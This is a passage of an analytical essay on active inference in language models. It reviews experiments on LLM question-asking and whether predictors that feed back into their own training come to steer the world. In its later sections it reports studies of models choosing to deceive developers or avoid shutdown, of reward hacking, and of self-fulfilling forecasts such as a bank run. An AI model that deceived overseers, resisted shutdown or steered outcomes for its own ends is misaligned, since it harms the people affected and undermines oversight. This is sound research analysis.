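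Matching the planner is a stricter standard than minimising one-step expected free energy. An agent with no preference among the answers minimises one-step expected free energy by asking the question expected to yield the most information. An even split now can leave groups that are hard to divide later, so even a perfect one-step agent might ask more questions than the planner. The result shows that the models planned imperfectly, but it doesn't measure how far they departed from active inference.

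Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, added a choice between asking and acting. In their game, Collaborative Battleship, one player sees a partly revealed board and can either fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question of a teammate who sees the whole board. The researchers recorded 126 games among 42 people, then had Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play on the same boards.

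Llama 4 Scout wasted 18.5% of its questions and GPT-4o wasted 14.6%, asking questions whose answers could give them no new information. People and GPT-5 rarely did this. The weaker models also asked an average of 14 or 15 of the 15 questions allowed, and Llama tended to ask them all at the start. People and GPT-5 asked about eight and kept some for later.

GPT-5 stopped at eight questions, which looks like the stopping behaviour that active inference predicts. However, the rules limited the number of questions without attaching a penalty to each one, such as the loss of a shot. GPT-5 may have stopped because further answers seemed to be worth too little, or because it had learned from human text that people don't ask endless questions. Among the human pairs, those who asked more questions also aimed better (a correlation of 0.68), so some may have stopped while useful information was still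 available. Varying the penalty for asking a question would show whether players weighed it against the value of the answer.

### Adding the calculation or training it in

One remedy is to let a separate program calculate the value of information. Grand and colleagues wrote one that kept a sample of boards consistent with the answers so far. The language model proposed several questions, and the program chose the one with the highest expected information gain. This eliminated almost all of the wasted questions and increased the average gain by up to 0.227 bits per question. The maximum possible gain was 0.531 bits per question, because the program assumed that one answer in ten would be wrong.

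But better questions alone hardly improved Llama's and GPT-4o's aim, raising their scores by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782, both above GPT-5's unaided score of 0.716. GPT-5's play did not improve significantly when the program chose its questions or shots. The weaker models seem to have had trouble mainly with using the answers, and GPT-5 had less trouble with this.

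The program that made Llama and GPT-4o so much better did not give information any value of its own. It asked a question if

0.95 × chance of a hit after the answer > chance of a hit now

For example, if the best shot had a 40% chance of hitting and an answer would raise that to 50% on average, the program would ask, because 0.95 × 0.50 is 0.475, which is more than 0.40. If the answer would raise the chance to only 42%, the program would fire, because 0.95 × 0.42 is 0.399. Under this rule, an answer has value only for improving the next shot.

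Dutta and colleagues tested a program that did include a penalty for asking questions. GPT-4o had to write product descriptions for a simulated user who wanted a particular tone, length and format. The program could ask about each of these before GPT-4o wrote anything, with a penalty of 24 tokens for the first question, 48 for the second and 72 for the third. On 24 new tasks, the best version of the program met the requirements nine times, compared with once when it asked nothing. Average token use rose from 112 to 219.

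The checker in this experiment did not assess tone, so the answer to a question about tone could not affect the result, even though the question was just as informative as one about format. The successful program gave tone a quarter of the weight of format, so it did not treat all information as equally valuable. Dutta and colleagues also derive a rule for such cases, under which an agent asks a question only if the expected improvement in its final decision outweighs the penalty for asking.

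Another remedy is to train the model to explore. Schmied and colleagues trained a Gemma model on bandit problems with reinforcement learning, and it then tried about half of the ten options. When they gave it an extra point of reward for choosing an untried option, it tried 70%. Supervised fine-tuning on the UCB algorithm's choices brought the model's performance close to UCB's.

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a program that tracked probabilities and asked the most informative question. The model learned to write down the program's current belief and next question. The three tasks were working out hidden logic circuits, recommending a film after asking about a user's tastes, and guessing a secret word.

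| Task and measure | Before training | Trained on this task | Program it imitated | Trained only on the other two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: fully solved | 0% | 93% | 100% | 0% |
| Films: found the user's favourite | 3% | 35% | 41% | 3% |
| Secret word: average attempts | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 30.0 |

Learning only the questions was sometimes not enough. A model trained this way found the user's favourite film 8.5% of the time. A program that drew the conclusion from the same questions and answers found it 30.5% of the time, so the model, as in Battleship, had gathered information that it could not use.

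The training also failed to transfer to new tasks. When Li and colleagues trained the model on two tasks and tested it on the third, any improvement was no larger than chance could explain. On the circuit task, the model asked worse questions after training, and the answers to them were enough to identify the circuit in only 5% of cases, compared with 46% before. Li and colleagues also trained the model to rank possible questions by information gain, but this ability didn't transfer to a new task either.

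The model seems to have learned how to solve each task rather than how to judge the value of information in general. An active inference agent should be able to apply the same calculation to a new task once it has a suitable generative model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only two tasks may have lacked a good enough generative model of the third, so the failure is not decisive. But it does show that asking highly informative questions in one setting is poor evidence of a general drive to reduce uncertainty. The tasks also didn't test whether the model would stop when another question was no longer worth asking, because questions carried no separate penalty.

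### What would favour active inference?

Reinforcement learning can produce most of the behaviour in these experiments. If an agent's reward for an outcome o is ln p*(o) plus a bonus equal to the agent's information gain, maximising reward is the same as minimising expected free energy. Dutta and colleagues accept this overlap and treat active inference as a useful way to design agents rather than as a rival to reinforcement learning.

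An agent's choices cannot distinguish active inference from reinforcement learning with exactly this reward, but a suitable experiment could still rule out narrower explanations. Researchers could let an agent buy answers in an unfamiliar task, varying the prices and the agent's initial uncertainty. Some answers would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the task but could not affect the reward.

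An agent that pursued only reward would never give up any of it for those answers. An active inference agent would do so if the loss were small enough and its generative model included what the answers were about. Researchers would have to check that the agent had not mistaken the answers for useful ones, and that its training had not included a bonus for information.

Active inference also makes a more specific prediction about how much an agent will give up to get information. In the formula for expected free energy, halving the preferred probability of an outcome adds 1 bit to its score, the same as losing 1 bit of information. Researchers could estimate an agent's preferences from choices in which there was nothing to learn, then predict how much it would give up for an answer. If the same rate of exchange held across several unfamiliar tasks, that would be much better evidence for active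 inference than an ability to ask good questions. The prediction is much weaker if researchers can adjust a factor like λ separately for each task.

An agent that values information could still fail such a test by miscalculating the gain. To check this, researchers could tell it the expected gain and price of each question. If it then bought the right answers, poor calculation or planning would explain its earlier mistakes. If it still chose badly, the problem would be in how it weighed information or acted on the result. Gemma had this second kind of problem, often failing to choose the option it had correctly identified with UCB.

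Several of the older failures have disappeared in newer models. GPT-5-mini can identify the best option from a history that GPT-4 failed on, o1 discovered far more elements than people did, and GPT-5 rarely wasted questions in Battleship. But newer models still asked unnecessary questions in Dutta and colleagues' game, and GPT-5 still repeated known recipes. Today's leading models are all newer than GPT-5.4, the newest model in these experiments. They can complete much longer tasks, so they may well plan their questions better, but that would not show whether they stop when another question isn't worth asking.

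## Do predictors become agents when their outputs feed back to them?

Whether feedback makes a predictor an agent depends on whether training gives the predictor credit for the effects of its outputs. Ordinary retraining on data the model has influenced does not give this credit, although it can still greatly change both the model and the world. Reinforcement learning does, and releasing several models and keeping the most successful can too.

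### The claim

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit and colleagues predicted that language models would become more like agents once the effects of their outputs fed back into their training. The models would learn to change the world to match their predictions, "driven purely by the prediction error minimization objective", even if nobody had tried to make them agents. Kulveit later told Filan that this makes a purely predictive system unstable.

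*Predictive Minds* lists three ways outputs could feed back to models, from slowest to fastest. Model-written text could end up on the web and in the next model's training data. Developers could fine-tune a model on its conversations with users. Or a model could learn continuously, with each user's reply updating its weights.

Kulveit's 2023 post *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* suggests a mechanism, in a part labeled speculative. Suppose a model finds a very good way to explain a mathematical formula. Many people learn the explanation from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next model trains on those papers and blogs, so training strengthens any computation that produces the explanation. The post stresses that this doesn't require the model to want anything.

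The mechanism is plausible, but it selects for explanations that people copy, which aren't necessarily the ones that make text easier to predict. Training would strengthen the same computation even if a schoolteacher had invented the explanation. If readers preferred repeating an explanation that led to more varied and less predictable discussions, that explanation would spread instead.

### Three loops with different objectives

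Outputs can return to a language model in at least three ways:

| Loop | What changes | What training minimises | Does training credit the effects of outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results return within a context | Later outputs, but not the weights | Nothing, because no training takes place | No |
| Reinforcement learning in an environment | The weights | The negative of the reward, plus any KL penalty | Yes |
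| Retraining on data the model has influenced | The weights | Next-token loss on the new data | Ordinarily no |

Within a context, an agent can respond to the results of its actions, but any tendency to pursue a particular result must come from earlier training. Feeding a model's outputs back to it can still degrade what it writes. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that a model's responses collapse when it wrote the documents it retrieves.

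Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to turn a predictor into something like an agent, since it rewards outputs for their effects. But the model learns to get reward, which is usually unrelated to prediction error. A coding agent rewarded when its program passes the tests gets no extra reward for making the error messages easier to predict. It would only if developers defined the reward that way, for example as the negative surprisal of its next observation. Agents trained by reinforcement learning therefore support the idea that predictors become agents when their outputs feed back to them, but not Kulveit's explanation of why.

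Of the three loops, retraining on influenced data is the real test of the claim because it is the only one in which training minimises prediction error on data the model helped produce. An earlier model may have influenced a later corpus, but that corpus is fixed during the next training run, as it is in ordinary pretraining.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, the rate makes a default more likely. Traffic forecasts similarly affect which roads people take.

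Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for such forecasts. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best forecast for the data that result from using it, so retraining would leave it unchanged. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each forecast is scored on the data that would result from using it.

Suppose that forecasting an event with probability q gives the event an actual probability of

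p(event) = 0.1 + 0.8q

If the first forecast is 0.9, the event happens 82% of the time. A model that retrains on the results then forecasts 0.82, which lowers the actual probability to 0.756. Each round of retraining moves the forecast a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, where the forecast and the actual probability agree.

A predictor optimised through its own influence would end up somewhere else. Its loss is the entropy of the event plus the KL divergence of the event's actual distribution from the forecast:

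| | Forecast | Actual probability | Entropy | KL divergence | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Optimal, high | 0.963 | 0.870 | 0.386 | 0.074 | 0.460 |
| Optimal, low | 0.037 | 0.130 | 0.386 | 0.074 | 0.460 |

The optimal forecasts are inaccurate. A forecast of 96% for something that happens 87% of the time is less accurate, but it makes the event easier to predict. The stable forecast of 50% is accurate, but moving it slightly in either direction would lower the loss. As in the example of the office drink orders, training on past data never produces this improvement.

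Both predictors have the same loss function and the same influence on the world, but because they are trained differently, only the second steers the world towards predictable outcomes. Someone could choose the steering procedure deliberately. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) notes that stable models can be far from optimal and develops algorithms for this kind of training.

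Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss function meets certain conditions and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. Otherwise, it can fail to converge.

Even when retraining converges, the result can be harmful. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers act on the forecast q, so the probability of a bank run is

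p(run) = q − 1.5 × (q − 0.1) × (q − 0.6) × (q − 0.9)

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run are each accurate once readers have reacted to them. Repeated retraining moves a forecast that starts below 60% to 10%, and one that starts above 60% to 90%. The predictor can therefore help to cause a bank run just because its first forecast was too high, even if it has no tendency to seek one.

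A predictor that minimised log loss through its own influence would bring about the run, because a run is slightly easier to predict than the bank's survival. In this example, forecasting a 97% chance of a run makes one 94% likely and gives the lowest possible loss, about 0.25 nats. The best forecast on the low side has a loss of about 0.30 nats.

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate when forecasts influence outcomes. For events with two possible outcomes, they designed scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. They proved that no scoring rule can guarantee this with more than two outcomes. Since a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, changing its loss function is unlikely to solve the problem in general.

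### Would a model trained on old data steer?

A model that learned only from historical text could still generalise in an unwanted way once its predictions start to have effects. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that training gave such a model no incentive either to account for its own influence or to ignore it. The training data contained no cases in which the model's predictions should have had an effect but did not.

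Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from old stock prices and news articles, then forecasts a share price a year ahead. If investors trade on its forecasts, a predicted fall could cause a sell-off and come true. A model that anticipated this might look for self-fulfilling forecasts, and it would score best by choosing one that was almost certain to come true. Because a forecast can affect its own accuracy, the model could do this without planning ahead to make later questions easier.

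Predictable worlds may be bad ones. Hubinger and colleagues note, for example, that living humans are harder to predict than dead ones. People would refuse to act on a forecast that obviously led to disaster, but this might only favour forecasts that look good to their readers. Sometimes it is also in nobody's individual interest to refuse. If the model forecasts a crash, each investor does better by selling, even though they would all prefer that nobody sold.

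One remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its answer. People could commit to discarding the answer whenever a random number generator produced a certain number, then ask the model to predict what would happen in that case. The answer could no longer affect its own accuracy, but it might be less useful. In the earlier example, if the event has a probability of 0.3 when nobody sees a forecast, publishing that figure would raise the probability to 0.34.

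Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this remedy. A model might expect other AI systems to predict its answer and act on it anyway. It might also infer from the unlikely random number that a deceptive AI had tampered with the generator. They think the predictions would probably have to be about worlds that contain no powerful AI systems.

A capable predictor might do all of this, but whether it would depends on how it generalises. The same lack of evidence in the training data is also compatible with a model that continues to predict text as though its answer had no effect.

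### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. An embedded agent considers whole "universes" that include the agent, and updates its beliefs about which one it is in. Standard theories instead treat the agent as separate from the world it is learning about. Meulemans and colleagues compare embedded agents to today's large pretrained models, which also predict both actions and observations.

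An embedded agent's own choices can be evidence about the world. Suppose two identical copies of an AI system must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other copy's choice will defect. An embedded agent expects its copy to reach the same decision, so it can have good reason to cooperate.

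The evidence here is real, unlike in the box game's self-delusion, because the two copies make the same choice by running the same program.

Embedded agents can also get stuck in their usual behaviour. An agent might believe that departing from this behaviour would be strong evidence that it lives in a universe with very low rewards. It would then never depart from it, and so never find out that the belief was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any fixed way of behaving, there is some set of beliefs under which that behaviour is the agent's best choice.

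However, these agents use their predictions to choose actions that maximise reward. They have no built-in preference for predictable outcomes, so the theory shows that an agent can include itself in its predictions without acting to make those predictions come true. The ideal agents in the theory are also impossible to compute. They update their beliefs exactly, over a single unbroken history, whereas language models learn by gradient descent from batches of separate texts. Meulemans and colleagues regard closing that gap as a major open problem.

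### Training on model-written text

If retraining created a drive to change the world, one might expect a model's tendencies to grow stronger each time it was retrained on its own text. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and a mystical style they called "bliss", then trained each new generation on text from the previous one.

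With supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In one set of experiments, the models wrote free-form documents to roughly imitate web text returning to pretraining. A trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 example texts, but faded with 26. With enough data, bliss lasted for 20 generations without growing.

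Simple imitation explains why a trait would persist. If a model shows a trait in 30% of its texts, a new model that learns to predict those texts perfectly will also show it in 30% of its own. In performative prediction terms, every level of the trait is then a stable point.

Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train models to prefer the previous generation's responses over the original model's. When each generation continued from the previous one's weights, traits often kept growing, sometimes to an extreme. When each generation started from the original weights, this growth mostly disappeared. The preference for newer responses gave training a direction, which imitation alone had lacked.

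The experiments are also a limited test of Kulveit's claim because the models had no wider world to influence. Text passed straight from one model to the next, with no readers or outside events in between.

Random errors can produce another kind of change, called model collapse, in which models trained on their own output lose variety. *RAG Collapse* illustrates this with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and makes a new die that matches those results, the new die can never land on 2. Ten rolls of a fair die have a 73% chance of missing at least one number, and repeating the process can remove more numbers but cannot bring any back.

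Collapse makes text more predictable, as a drive to reduce prediction error would, but its cause is random sampling. A fair die has an entropy of 1.79 nats, and a die that has lost one number has at most 1.61, but no process chose the missing number for its effect on later predictions. Mixing in other data limits the damage. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, reports a proof that keeping the original human text and adding model-written text to it keeps the drift bounded.

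Developers may not always be able to separate a model's past outputs from other training text. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) studied a mathematical model of a text generator whose past outputs are mixed into its training examples. They found that methods resembling data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering helped in some cases, but proved that these methods can fail in others.

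### How text about AI affects later models

Language models can also learn how to behave from descriptions of AI. Kulveit told Filan that models from companies other than OpenAI often called themselves ChatGPT, which he attributed to the amount of text about ChatGPT on the web. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the more serious possibility that text predicting AI will be hard to align could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. It cites evidence that training a model on documents about reward hacking makes the model more likely to reward hack.

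Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different collections of text. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI assistant could choose a safe action or a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding being shut down. Some of the scenarios came from the same source material as documents they had added to the training text, while others were new:

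| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, related scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Those describing good behaviour had a much larger effect than those describing misaligned AI, whose harmful effect did not extend to new scenarios. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the related scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text alone. The model trained with documents about misaligned AI also behaved better than the ordinary model, though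 not as well as the one trained with documents about good behaviour.

This is strong evidence that text about AI can affect how a later model behaves, at least in multiple-choice scenarios. It covers only half of a feedback loop, because the researchers had other models write the extra documents and did not let the new models' behaviour produce further text. Training taught the models what an AI assistant was likely to do, and they answered accordingly when asked to play that part. They did not act to make a prophecy come true.

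### What users choose to keep

Real deployment usually adds selection to the feedback loop, because people are more likely to share or reuse outputs they like. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that the web text used to train GPT-3.5 already included GPT-3 outputs that users had chosen to share.

They simulated this process with a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and three kinds of planning puzzle. In each generation, the model attempted 1,000 puzzles of one kind. A program kept only the correct solutions, with priority given to shorter plans, and the model trained on these and correct solutions from earlier generations. After five generations, the number of solved puzzles had risen by 196% for stacking blocks, 401% for directing Mars rovers and 196% for pushing boxes around a warehouse. Later models also found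 longer plans. In the block puzzles, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while many of the fifth generation's had up to 35.

Each generation was trained only to predict the text of the solutions. But training on selected solutions is a form of reinforcement learning, as in the proof by Wang, Shen and colleagues. Corrêa and colleagues showed that this also holds when some solutions come from earlier generations. User selection can therefore act as a reward that no developer specified, and that reward could conflict with the goals of safety training.

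Selection can quickly change what models write. Suppose a model writes two kinds of answer equally often, and users share the first kind 80% of the time and the second kind 40% of the time. If each new model exactly reproduces the mix of shared answers, the first kind makes up 67% of answers in the next generation, then 80%, then 89%. This shift depends on what users share, so it would happen even if the first kind of answer made later text harder to predict.

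Some developers deliberately select for users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot system that logs millions of interactions with users and uses high-quality samples to make the next version more engaging. Models in such a loop may well come to influence people, but they would do so because the selection favours engagement. A drive towards predictability could arise if developers instead kept new text only if the current model could easily predict it, since this would favour outputs that led to such text.

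### Testing for a drive towards predictability

None of these language-model studies isolates a drive to make the world predictable. The closest test, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), used very simple learners. In one task, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other stopped varying in the next round, which made it easy to predict. The learner could therefore reduce its error in the next round by making a worse prediction in the current one.

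In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make their later tasks easier. They often did when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. This selection favors models whose earlier predictions made their current task easier, even though each model still trains only on its immediate error. In a simulated news service, population-based training also made recommendations more accurate and changed users' interests faster.

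An extra selection step isn't always necessary. In a related task, an agent that was meant to maximize only its immediate reward could earn more in the next round by cooperating now. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, kept cooperating in three of five runs without population-based training. Its past and present choices were usually the same, so its estimate of the value of cooperating now included rewards that came from its earlier cooperation.

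Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented the problem in these simple tasks by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence benefited a different learner. The method did not work well in the simulated news service.

Researchers could adapt the first task for language models. Suppose each document starts with "red" or "blue", chosen by a coin toss, so the accurate forecast is always 50%. Whenever the model gives "red" a probability above 60%, the next document contains routine text with an average surprisal of 1 nat per token. Otherwise, it contains varied text with an average of 5 nats per token. Raising the forecast from 50% to just over 60% would raise the average loss on the colour by about 0.02 nats, but would lower the loss on the next document's text by an average of 4 nats per token.

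A control group would receive documents that depended on another model's forecasts, so its own forecasts would not affect what it read. The researchers would also run versions in which "blue" led to the routine text. If the other models' forecasts favoured whichever colour led to routine text, and the control group's did not, the other models would be steering. Model collapse couldn't explain this result, because random errors would favour the wrong colour as often as the right one.

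The experiment should compare several training procedures, including repeated retraining, continuous learning and selection among many models. Reinforcement learning that rewards low surprisal would show whether the models could learn to steer at all. If repeated retraining on prediction error alone produced steering, that would strongly support Kulveit's claim. If steering appeared only with selection or reinforcement learning, the feedback loop alone would not explain it.

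To rule out habit, the researchers could tell the trained model that the colours had swapped roles. A model that was choosing forecasts for their effects should switch them immediately.
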